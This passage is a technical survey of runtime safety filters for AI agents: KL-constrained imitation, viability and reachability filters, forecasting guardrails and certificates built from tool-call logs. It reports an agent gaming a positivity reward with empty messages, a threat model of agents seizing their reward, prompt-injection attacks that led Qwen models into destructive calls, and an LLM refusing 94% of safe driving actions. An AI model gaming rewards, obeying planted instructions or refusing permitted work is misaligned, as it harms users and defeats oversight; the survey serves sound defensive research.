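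Stated more exactly, for any value v below the best achievable there is a policy π that earns more than v and satisfies, in bits,

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)).

Here ξ is the imitator, h is the history so far, U is the agent's utility function, K of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and d is a small constant. The last term covers a number that the program needs to search for a good policy. If the terms add up to 20 bits, the penalty for the switch is about 14 nats over the agent's whole lifetime.

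The bound does not depend on the demonstrator's conduct or the length of the agent's future. More training data helps only by making it harder to find a simple event that has never happened, and it helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving. The result is worrying if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because an agent can secure it only by taking control of its own reward. This danger is an assumption of the argument, not part of the theorem.

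No real model carries out Solomonoff induction, so they also ran an experiment. An agent built on the language model Mixtral played a teacher, and an unmodified copy played the student. The agent earned a reward of up to 1 for each student reply, based on a separate program's rating of how positive the reply was. Its divergence budget for the whole conversation was fixed at either 10 or 20 nats.

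The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student usually sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of the budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so continuing used almost none of the budget and the constraint did little to discourage this odd behaviour.

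Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model rated the unmodified base model's transcripts above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons. Empty messages were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the divergence per word was lower. A small average divergence therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is close to the original.

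The experiment supports only part of the theory. As the theory predicts, training amplified silence, a simple behaviour to which the imitator still assigned some probability. But the agent did not wait for an unprecedented event, and the harm was limited to a rude teacher. A hard threshold on each action might also have blocked the first silences, which a total budget allowed.

On the forum where Cohen and colleagues presented the paper, one reader replied that imitation may be no more limited than reward, because an agent that can work out from past rewards what would earn reward in a new situation can probably also work out what normal behaviour would be there. Another answered that reward generalises further, because people can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if it involves steps they would never have taken. That seems right about judging results, but it also explains why developers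 will be tempted to relax the constraint. A third reader suggested penalising divergence at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation has to look normal, as well as each word. Nobody in the exchange tested this, but it would address the complaint in another forum post, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans.

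Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If any hypothesis in the set gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Its requests for help become rarer over time. As long as the true description of the demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, an agent within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute a usable version. Even a perfect one would guard only against conduct that the demonstrator avoids, so if the demonstrator routinely changed live databases without testing, the agent could too.

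### Avoiding both known failures and unfamiliar states

A partial repair is to compute the viability kernel of the states that are both familiar and free of known failure, as Seo and colleagues do. Their filter uses the combined margin

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where z is the world model's picture of the situation and ℓ(z) is negative in known failures. The number u measures how unfamiliar the last move was, ε is the threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the robot has failed in a known way or if its last move was too unfamiliar.

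To measure u, they train several networks to predict the next state, each with a range of uncertainty. They take the spread of all the predictions together and subtract the average spread within each network's own prediction. This removes the uncertainty due to chance and leaves the uncertainty that more data could reduce. Suppose the networks are predicting a coin toss. If each gives heads and tails equal probability, the total spread is large, but the spread within each prediction is just as large, so u is zero. If half predict heads with certainty and the other half predict tails with certainty, the total spread is the same, but u is large because there is no spread within each prediction.

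The subtraction made the filter interfere much less. When the robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, a version that used the total spread cut failures to 18%, slightly below the main version's 20%. But it overrode half of the robot's steps, and 28% of runs ended without a result. The robot completed the task safely in only 54% of runs, compared with 58% without any filter and 72% with the main version. A filter that used familiarity alone reached 71%, so adding known failures mostly turned failed runs into unfinished ones. Two standard methods that make learned values more pessimistic, but don't check for unfamiliar moves, had failure rates of 33% and 41%, compared with 41% without a filter.

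The threshold needs to be set carefully. In the test with a simulated car, raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 left that share almost unchanged but cut the share of safe states recognised from 93% to 85%. Conformal prediction, the statistical method that sets the threshold, guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on how many dangerous moves the filter misses.

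The combined filter corrects one kind of error among the four cases by forbidding any familiar state that somebody has labelled a failure or that leads unavoidably to one. It still forbids safe unfamiliar states, so an agent in a hazardous routine can't leave it by an unfamiliar route.

The filter still misses familiar hazards that nobody has labelled. Suppose the database agent's 5,000 untested changes all went well, so none is labelled a failure. Networks trained on them will all predict that the next change will go well too. If the log does contain one accident, the networks may all predict that accidents are very rare, and the filter will treat that small risk as chance and subtract it. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for this kind of chance, so it protects against the expected outcome instead of the worst one. They add that a world model can be wrong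 about familiar situations, that the networks' disagreement may not reflect the gaps in what the model has learned, and that the method assumes the system starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances.

Designers can catch more of the hazards in familiar states by labeling warning signs as failures, as the aviation authority did with cracked turbine blades. If accidents happen once in 10,000 visits and near misses once in 100, a log of 5,000 visits will contain about 50 near misses but probably no accidents. This doesn't help with hazards that give no warning, such as deleting the last backup.

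## Learned viability filters for language-model agents

Most learned filters tested on robots take numbers or camera images as input. A language-model agent mostly reads text, such as a web page or the output of a command, and acts by writing text. Pandya, Bland and colleagues adapted the safety value to such agents in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They call the resulting filter ReGuard, short for "recovery guardrail".

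### What changes when an agent acts through text

The filter can't see the true state of the world. A shopping agent reads the text of a web page, but the user may care about a bank balance that the page doesn't show. The page may also leave out what the agent did a minute ago. ReGuard therefore works on an encoding of recent history:

zₜ = E(the last H observations and the actions between them).

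Here E turns text into lists of numbers, as language models do internally, and H can be as large as the model's memory allows.

A language-model agent's action is also text, and it changes the world only when a program or person carries it out. A program can turn "steer left" into a steering command. If the agent is advising a human driver, the car turns only if the driver follows the advice.

Failure means an outcome in the world, such as a collision or a balance below the user's monthly living costs, regardless of the words used. A filter trained on outcomes could therefore have let Grigorev's agent run `terraform destroy` before the state files were swapped and blocked it afterwards, as long as the history the filter read was enough to distinguish the two cases.

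### How ReGuard works

The viability kernel becomes a set of encodings, which Pandya and colleagues call the *maximal latent safe set*. It is much like Bajcsy and Fisac's set of safe starting points. Pandya and colleagues add a decoder D, which translates an encoding back into a state of the world, so that the failure set F can consist of real outcomes. One encoding may fit several states, all of which must then lie outside F. For example, a page that shows a full cart is compatible with many bank balances. The paper mentions this in a footnote but otherwise treats D as giving a single estimate, so its safe set is only as accurate as that estimate.

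The safety value V(z) works as it does for robots, but each action also gets a value of its own,

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), average of V(z′) },

where s′ is the next state and z′ the next encoding. The average covers everything that might happen next, which makes this definition weaker than one based on the worst case. If an action leads to a value of +1 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%, the average is 0.8, and the filter can let it through. In the driving tests this didn't matter, because the car's movements involved no chance.

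The switching rule lets the agent's action through if Q(z, a) is above zero and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q.

To learn Q, Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, with the same discounted safety backup that engineers use for robots. A language model normally gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score for how likely it is. In ReGuard, the score becomes the token's safety value. *From Refusal to Recovery* describes two adjustments that this requires:

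- A message may consist of many tokens, but the world changes only once the message is complete. The tokens in the middle therefore keep the present margin, and training applies the discount only at the end of the message.
- The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and a model trained purely for safety soon writes gibberish. The usual remedy is a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, but this would shift the values, and the filter needs zero to remain the boundary of safety. Training instead considers only the tokens that the original model finds most likely.

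In the driving task, the car also has a finish line, and a modified version of the backup checks whether the car can reach it without crashing first. ReGuard therefore learns an estimate of the viable-capture basin, so its fallback policy steers the car toward the finish line as well as away from obstacles.

### Results in driving

The simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s. At each step, the agent reads a text description of the distances and angles to two round obstacles and to the edges of the track, then picks a steering direction from a multiple-choice list. The true state consists of only three numbers, so Pandya and colleagues could train a second filter directly on the state as a benchmark. Training this filter took an hour on one graphics card, while ReGuard, which had to learn from the text, took 66 hours on the same kind of card.

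In the first test, each method's recovery policy drove the car the whole time:

| What steered the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Text policy trained on that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Text policy trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
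| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard comes fairly close to the yardstick without access to the state. The comparison with the large models is less informative, because they were not trained on the task and GPT-5 was run with almost no reasoning time. Newer models might do much better.

ReGuard also refused only 1% of safe actions, meaning those after which the best available recovery could still have saved the car. GPT-5 refused 94% of them.

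ReGuard's errors were failures to flag dangerous actions. Pandya and colleagues checked what happened when an action went ahead and ReGuard's fallback policy then took over. ReGuard had flagged only 56% of the actions after which the fallback failed. They attribute this to the learned value being close to what the best driver could achieve. The fallback is not the best driver, so the filter overestimates the fallback's ability to recover.

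This breaks the induction behind safety filters, which relies on the filter's actual fallback policy. A filter that assumes full braking, for example, will intervene too late if its fallback brakes only half as hard. An accurate estimate of the kernel is therefore not enough if the fallback can't keep the system inside it.

### Why a one-step classifier acts too late

In a second test, the filters intervened only when they detected danger. The same ReGuard model guarded three Llama agents with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The main comparison was with LlamaGuard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The standard version had not been trained on driving data, so Pandya and colleagues trained an equivalent classifier on 200,000 examples, each labelled by whether the next step ended in failure.

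The car's turning circle shows what is wrong with that label. In the scale of the text descriptions, the car has a turning radius of 12 metres and the obstacles have a radius of 10 metres. A car heading for the middle of an obstacle stays clear of it only if it starts its sharpest turn at a distance of at least

√((12 + 10)² − 12²) ≈ 18.4 metres

from the centre, or 8.4 metres from the edge. The classifier learns to raise the alarm when the next step would end in the obstacle. Unless a single step covers more than 8.4 metres, the car is already doomed by then.

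Pandya and colleagues paired the classifier with a better recovery policy, the text policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove all the time. The success rate barely improved because the policy got control too late. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents.

The classifier on its own nevertheless had the lowest failure rate. Its only response to danger is to stop, which the researchers implemented by ending the simulation before the crash. These runs didn't count as failures, but they didn't reach the goal either, so the success rate was no higher than without a filter. A real car would have continued into the obstacle. Any evaluation that treats a refusal as a safe ending has this problem, unless the refusal leads to a safe stop.

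### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping test, the agent has to bring a cart under a $50 budget and can remove only five items before checkout. One cart held seven items worth $469.89, priced at $209.99, $101.99, $68.50, $34.00, $23.95, $16.99 and $14.47. An unguarded Llama agent removed the $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47 items, in that order. The third removal made the budget impossible to meet, because the agent had only two removals left and the two cheapest remaining items cost $50.99 together. The agent removed two more items and checked out at $118.98.

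Here the agent left the viability kernel without any visible sign of trouble. Every step lowered the total, and the text of the step that made failure unavoidable was an ordinary request to remove an item. Whether that step was viable depended on the prices of the other items and the number of removals left.

ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, though GPT-4o had no training for the task. The three Llama models succeeded from four or five. Eight carts are too few to establish much, but the tie suggests that a general model can sometimes find the viable actions by itself, at least when the arithmetic is this simple.

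In the third test, ReGuard wrote advice to a simulated human, played by a Llama model, only when the human's intended action looked dangerous. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the simulated human listened only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%.

The filter had learned less about driving than these numbers suggest, because its prompt contained the correct steering action, taken from the filter that has access to the true state. ReGuard only had to put that action into persuasive words. When the adviser spoke at every step, the same small model without training got the ordinary listener to the goal in 82.4% of runs, and training raised this to 84.9%. Training helped more with the listener who needed convincing, raising success from 42.9% to 53.3%.

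ReGuard has no formal guarantee, unlike the certificates that *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* builds from agents' logs. The larger obstacle for open-ended agents is that ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably shows whether an action led to harm. The driving filter took 400,000 training iterations. For a coding agent, the simulator would be a copy of a company's systems in which the agent could repeatedly destroy the database. ReGuard also learns one fixed failure set, so a user with different concerns would need a different filter. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tries to avoid this with filters that take the constraint in words.

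### Reachability for generated text

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat text generation itself as the system that must stay within limits. The state is the list of numbers that a language model computes at its twentieth layer for its latest token. Because the model always picks the most likely next token, they can treat each state as having exactly one successor. The failure set contains the texts that a separate classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, rates as more likely than not to be offensive.

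They define the dangerous states as those from which every intervention fails, which matches the complement of the viability kernel. But the value function they compute is the smallest future margin if nobody intervenes, so it predicts where the text will go if left alone. The monitor may therefore flag a text that still has good continuations that the model wouldn't choose. In principle this errs on the safe side, since a text that stays inoffensive without intervention is viable.

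When the value falls below a threshold, the filter tries small random changes to the state and keeps the one with the highest value. Nothing ensures that any of these changes is enough.

Karnik and Bansal tested five open models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. On Llama2-7b, the version trained with the discounted backup flagged 98.5% of the completions that turned out offensive, but also 25% of the harmless ones. Two earlier methods were useless as monitors because one flagged nearly everything and the other nearly nothing. A 25% false-alarm rate is still high when most texts are harmless. On one test set, 14% of this model's completions were offensive. If the same rates applied there, about six in ten alarms would be false.

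The warnings came an average of 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive text, which leaves time to stop or steer. On prompts that had led to offensive answers, steering produced inoffensive ones in 54% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 48% for the earlier methods. Steering also made the answers less relevant to their prompts, including one that asked readers how they would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm.

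The classifier that defined failure during training also graded the results, so the steering may partly have learned to satisfy the classifier. And because offensiveness is a property of the words, a filter of this kind could stop an agent from insulting a customer but could not detect whether the agent is about to empty the customer's account.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) adds a proof to this approach. Its filter blocks any token that would take the expected safety score of the finished text below a floor c. The expected score of an unfinished text is an average over its possible next tokens, so at least one of them must keep the score the same or raise it. If the text starts above the floor, the filter can therefore always allow at least one token, for much the same reason that every state in the kernel has a viable action. The proof assumes exact scores,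 and it bounds only the average, so an individual text can still score below the floor.

### The Agent Viability Framework

Marín and Chaudhary draw on viability theory more explicitly than anyone else working on software agents. Their rule is to allow an action x only if

S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε,

where S(x) is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, B(x) is an estimated upper bound on the risk that nobody can observe directly, and ε is a safety margin. B is the sum of three terms. One measures how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from a reference period, another whether it treats groups of customers differently, and the last whether a series of harmless-looking actions forms a dangerous pattern.

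The main estimate of capacity is a density model, which gives the probability that an action belongs to the agent's normal behaviour. The drift term also measures distance from past behaviour. Much of the framework is therefore a familiarity constraint, and its weakness is that an agent whose normal behaviour is hazardous will score well.

A *viability index* between −1 and +1 summarises how far the agent is from its limits on drift, unequal treatment and instability. A controller monitors the index and can tighten the agent's limits or stop it, but only a human can directly loosen them. This protects against an attacker who tries to persuade the system to loosen its limits.

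Marín and Chaudhary prove that the viability kernel is never empty. They add all stopped states to the set in which the agent must remain, and rely on the fact that the agent can always stop. They call the theorem "deliberately weak", and it is, since it would hold for any agent with an off switch. It doesn't show that the agent can do any work within its limits, or that stopping leaves the world in a good state.

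The paper works through two invented cases instead of reporting a quantitative evaluation, and both raise doubts about the index. The first is the fraud by five transfers of $4,800, here with an approval threshold of $5,000. The index stays at about 0.91 out of 1 throughout. A separate rule catches the fraud by looking for three or more such transfers. By that description, the rule should have acted on the third transfer, but in the worked example it blocks the fifth, after the first four have moved $19,200.

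In the second case, a loan agent gradually rejects more applicants from a minority group. After 300 decisions, the framework extrapolates the index linearly and predicts that it will reach zero after about 1,219 more. The agent would break the limit on unequal treatment after 181 more. The index misses this because it averages over several limits, and two that are comfortably met offset the one that is failing. Marín and Chaudhary call the prediction conservative because it can't be earlier than the true crossing, but a warning system is dangerous when its predictions are late. They acknowledge the problem and rely on a separate check of the disparity, which intervenes at decision 300.

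They also say that the design errs toward false alarms rather than missed dangers. But the rewards that tune its thresholds set a penalty of 2 for a false alarm and only 1 for a miss.

Viability theory contributes useful questions here, such as how long the agent has left and what it can still do, but it does little to answer them. The framework's state consists of the monitor's own statistics, and it has no model of how the agent's actions change the world, so it can't work out from which states the agent could recover. Its index corresponds to the present margin ℓ, while a viability filter needs the safety value V. Having only the index is like knowing a car's distance from a wall and how fast the car is approaching it, but not the car's stopping distance.

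### Forecasting harm without a simulator

Developers who have no simulator can ask a language model to predict the consequences of an action. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses such predictions to filter the actions of agents that operate a computer. In one example, an agent upgrades the system's version of Python to get a project running. The upgrade fixes the immediate problem, but package managers and other services may depend on the old version, and repairing them could mean reinstalling the system.

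Before each action, SafePred uses a language model to predict the next screen and the action's long-term effect on the task. The model compares both with written safety policies. If it predicts a violation, the agent gets an explanation and has to propose another action, and if necessary another plan. SafePred doesn't simulate the steps in between, because errors would build up.

With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised policy compliance from 87% to 99% and task success from 22% to 35% on one benchmark. On another, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and task success from 63.1% to 97.6%. Most of these gains are not evidence of foresight, since all the attacks in the second benchmark were prompt injections, which Chen and colleagues class as short-term risks. On the tasks with long-term risks, the unprotected agent already complied 93.2% of the time. SafePred raised this to 100%, a gain of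 about three tasks. A simple safety prompt also reached 100%, but the agent then completed hardly any tasks.

*SafeMCP* (2026) trains a model to predict the next state, judge whether it is safe and then withdraw the tools that could do harm. Its training starts from 2,000 examples written with knowledge of the true outcomes. Withdrawing tools moves the agent towards the invariance kernel, the set of states from which it can't fail whatever it does.

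The most thorough test of such forecasts had mixed results. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on office-style digital workflows and simulated household tasks. When the agents could consult a forecast but were free to ignore it, safety scores on the digital tasks fell for two agents and rose slightly for the other two. When a forecast of a bad outcome blocked the action, all four scores rose, by between 3 and 10 points out of 100. On the household tasks, blocking raised the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe for one agent and lowered it for the other three. Blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens per digital task.

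Several of the seven forecasting models missed many more dangers when forecasting beyond the next action, which is where a viability filter most needs accurate forecasts. Their overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions are harmless, and a model can classify those correctly while missing the dangerous ones.

Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the forecasts to find out whether their content mattered. These are the results for one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, on the digital tasks:

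| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecasts, with blocking | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant content | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| True result of the action, from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent scored highest on safety when the model's forecasts were reversed, probably because it got so little done. A safety score alone therefore can't distinguish a filter that detects danger from one that just hinders the agent.

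The sandbox result is more surprising. Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what really happened, yet violations still occurred later in the run. Gaps in the sandbox's own checks may explain some of them. But even perfect knowledge of the next state is only enough to determine whether that state is in the constraint set. Whether it is in the kernel depends on what the agent could still do from there.

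## Certifying a tool-using agent from its logs

Few companies could build a simulated copy of their systems for an agent to damage thousands of times, but those that run agents usually have logs of each tool call and its result. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses such logs to build a safety filter with a certificate, an upper bound on the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm during one task. The bound applies to any language model that acts through the filter, so a company can switch models without certifying again.

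### From a transcript to a few facts

A transcript can grow without limit, so a filter can't have an entry for every possible transcript. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a few true-or-false facts that engineers choose for the job, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory or has permission to write files. The values of these facts make up the *abstract state*. The actions are types of tool call, and engineers can split one tool into several actions if its arguments matter, such as "delete in the test folder" and "delete in production". One action, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task.

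The certificate rests on four assumptions:

1. *The facts are sufficient.* Once the abstract state and the action are known, nothing else in the transcript changes the odds of what happens next. This is called the Markov property.
2. *Harm is irreversible.* An agent that has entered the failure set stays in it.
3. *Halting is safe.* From any state outside the failure set, HALT leads to a safe stop.
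4. *The environment responds to every model in the same way.* A file system carries out a deletion no matter which model requested it.

Engineers also have to list, for each abstract state and action, every state that could come next. They don't need to know the probabilities, and listing extra states only makes the certificate looser, but omitting a possible state invalidates it. Logs can't replace this list because no finite number of samples can rule out an outcome whose probability might be arbitrarily small, as Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*.

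Because halting is always safe, every state outside the failure set is viable, and nobody has to compute the viability kernel. The remaining problem is finding which actions are too risky to allow.

### The worst possible controller

The filter is a table of permitted actions for each abstract state, and HALT is always among them. To certify it, Baheri and Wei assume that the agent behind it does as much damage as the permitted actions allow. Let Wₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm that any such agent could reach from state s within k steps. It is 1 in the failure set and 0 after a halt. Everywhere else, W₀ is 0 and

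Wₖ(s) = max over permitted a of ( sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × Wₖ₋₁(s′) ),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Suppose an untested change to a live database destroys data once in 10,000 times. The worst agent makes such a change at every step, so W₁ is 0.0001 and W₁₀ is about 0.001.

An agent that reads the whole transcript, or acts at random, can't do more harm than this formula allows. The facts already contain everything that helps predict the next state, so the rest of the transcript gives a malicious agent no advantage.

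This is closer to the invariance kernel than to the viability kernel, because the filter removes actions until the agent is unlikely to fail whichever of the remaining actions it takes. The guarantee allows a small risk of failure and covers only a fixed number of steps, T.

### Estimating the odds

The formula would complete the certificate if the probabilities were known, but they have to be estimated from the logs. An agent's logs are a biased sample because its next action depends on what has just happened. Suppose a tool fails half the time, and an agent retries it until it works once, then never uses it again. The share of failures in such a log averages 31%, not 50%.

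Baheri and Wei avoid this bias by fixing a number n for each state-action pair before anyone looks at the logs. They use exactly the first n results for that pair and discard the rest, so the result of a visit doesn't affect whether the visit is counted.

Kueffner and colleagues found that most published methods for this kind of problem collect data until the estimate looks precise enough, then apply a formula that is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. This invalidates the methods' correctness proofs. Kueffner and colleagues instead use *confidence sequences*, which are ranges that hold at every sample size at once. For logs that already exist, Baheri and Wei recommend either confidence sequences or a separate batch of held-out data.

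From the n results, they estimate the odds of each outcome and allow for an error of up to

β = √( (2/n) ln( (2ᵏ − 2) R / δ ) ).

- β, the *confidence radius*, is the largest allowed distance between the estimated odds and the true ones. The distance is the sum of the differences over all outcomes. With two outcomes, an error of 0.02 in one means an opposite error of 0.02 in the other, so the distance is 0.04.
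- n is the number of results used for this state-action pair.
- k is the number of outcomes on the engineers' list for the pair. The term 2ᵏ − 2 counts the groups of outcomes whose combined probability could be wrong.
- R is the number of state-action pairs whose odds have to be estimated.
- δ is the accepted probability that the true odds of at least one pair lie outside its radius.

With k = 2, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.064 at n = 4,000 and 0.043 at n = 9,118. In a test described below, 4,000 was the visit quota, and 9,118 was the visit count of the least-visited pair that reached its quota.

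The certificate then uses the worst odds within the radius, which the computation finds for each action by moving up to β/2 of the probability from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous ones. The result goes into the formula for Wₖ. If the log contains 5,000 untested changes without an accident, and data loss is on the list of outcomes, then with the same R and δ the probability that a change destroys data could still be as high as 2.9%, or up to 25% over ten steps. The filter therefore doesn't treat a clean log as proof that a familiar action is safe, whereas a familiarity constraint would.

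If the log contains fewer than n results for a pair, the method allows any odds over the listed outcomes. An action the agent has never taken in some state therefore counts as certain to have its worst listed outcome. If that outcome is harm, the ceiling for the action is 1. But if nothing on the list leads to harm, the filter can permit the action even though it is new. For example, the database agent could build its first test copy, which a familiarity constraint would forbid.

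By the main theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, every agent that keeps to the permitted actions has a probability of causing harm within T steps no higher than the computed ceiling. The ceiling limits the risk in each task, while δ is the maximum chance that the logs were misleading and the ceiling is wrong. With δ = 0.05, about one company in twenty could have a certificate that doesn't hold, although the real share is probably lower because the method is cautious.

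### Removing one action at a time

A filter that permits only HALT has a ceiling of zero, so a certified filter always exists. To find a more useful one, Baheri and Wei start from the opposite end:

1. Permit every action and compute the ceiling.
2. If it exceeds the risk budget ε, find the actions that the worst-case agent would use.
3. Compute how much the ceiling would fall if each of these were forbidden.
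4. Forbid the one that lowers the risk most for its cost, preferring removals that leave the goal reachable. If a single removal would meet the budget, choose among those that do.
5. Compute the ceiling again and repeat until it is within the budget.

The penalty for forbidding an action increases with how often a competent agent would use it, so actions that the task never needs are forbidden first. Without this weighting, the easiest way to lower the risk would be to forbid the few moves available at the start, which would keep the agent safe but unable to proceed.

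The procedure doesn't always find the least restrictive filter, but it can use the same logs to choose the filter and to certify it. The theorem requires only that the true odds lie within the radii, and if they do, the ceilings for all possible filters are valid simultaneously.

Baheri and Wei checked the theorem on a small problem where they knew the true odds. An agent has to cross a seven-by-seven grid without entering the nine cells in the middle, and 16% of its moves slip. From 12,000 logged runs and a risk budget of 10%, the method built a filter with a ceiling of 7.2% on the risk. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the process on 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the ceiling or the budget.

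Caution made the filter more restrictive. The filter forbade 50.5% of the state-action pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used the results it discarded. For one fixed filter, increasing the data from 3,000 runs to 120,000 lowered the ceiling from 18.9% to 2.3%.

### Five filters built from the same logs

The second test is closer to a real agent's work. In a file-system sandbox, an agent has to get confirmation and then make an authorised change to a production folder. The abstract state records four yes-or-no facts: whether the agent is in the protected folder, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. This gives 16 states and, with six actions, 96 state-action pairs.

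The sandbox contains two routes to harm. The agent can give itself access to production before it has confirmation and then write or delete there, or it can delete something elsewhere and then send data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never took either route, so they contain no trace of the hazards. Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs, with a risk budget of 5% over ten steps, and then let an adversary act through each one. The table shows averages over 200 repetitions:

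| Filter | Certified risk | Harm by an adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Specific to the logged agent | 0, for that agent only | 100% | 0% |
| Count threshold | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Robust | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

The plug-in filter treats the frequencies in the log as the true odds. The log contained no accidents, so the filter certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and the adversary caused harm every time. Plug-in filters can also fail when the data include hazards. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) built filters for simple games and a streaming task by sampling every state-action pair in a simulator. With small and moderate samples, the plug-in version often missed the required level of safety, while a version that allowed for estimation error met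 it.

The filter specific to the logged agent failed because the adversary behaved differently from that agent. Any monitor that learns an agent's habits has this weakness. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also reduces an agent's traces to true-or-false facts, but uses them to predict what the agent is likely to do. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to 39 seconds ahead. It learned each model of an agent's behavior from only 30 traces, far too few for a formal guarantee, and a company that replaced its agent would have to learn the model again.

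The count threshold is a familiarity constraint: it forbids any action that appears in the logs fewer than ten times in a given state. Both the threshold and the robust filter kept the adversary from doing harm, but the threshold ruled out 77 of the 96 state-action pairs, while the robust filter ruled out four. This difference didn't affect the scripted agent, which succeeded in 99% of runs behind every filter because it never needed the forbidden actions. An agent with a different task might need many of them.

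The robust filter also used the engineers' lists of outcomes that could lead to harm, which the count threshold and the plug-in filter don't use. These lists included the hazards missing from the logs, and the filter's result seems to come almost entirely from them. With a quota of 4,000 results, any permitted action that could lead directly to harm would add about three percentage points to the ceiling each time the agent used it. A ceiling of zero therefore means that the four removals closed every listed route to harm. An engineer could have found those routes without any logs by applying the deletion method for finite systems to the lists. The statistics matter more in problems like the grid, where slips put some risk on nearly every useful route.

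### Trials with language models

Baheri and Wei then applied the same robust filter to language models. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, each at two randomness settings. With the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, which ran 150 episodes each. In 39 of the 150, the agent read a file in which an attacker had placed an instruction to take a destructive action. If the filter blocked a call, the model could propose another, but the episode ended after four blocked calls in a row.

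None of the 1,050 filtered episodes ended in harm. Without the filter, the share of harmful episodes ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the controller. These are the results for four of them, with the models at their least random setting:

| Controller | Harm without filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
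| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The largest model caused harm only under attack, and without the filter the attack worked in 31 of 39 episodes. The filter stopped every attack by blocking the destructive calls, and the model's success rate stayed the same.

The 3B model improved because the filter let it correct the order of its calls. It tried to change its permissions before it had confirmation, but when the filter blocked that call and asked for another, the model often went back and got confirmation. A filter that halted at the first forbidden call would have been equally safe, but these episodes would have ended in failure. The 1.5B model also always began with the forbidden call, but it never recovered.

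Nobody could have predicted the 3B model's improvement from logs of it running without a filter. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that when blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, logs of an unfiltered agent may not be enough to predict how much useful work it will lose behind a filter. The safety ceiling doesn't have this problem, because it covers every way the agent might react. A company that wants to know how useful its agent will be behind a filter has to run it with the filter in place.

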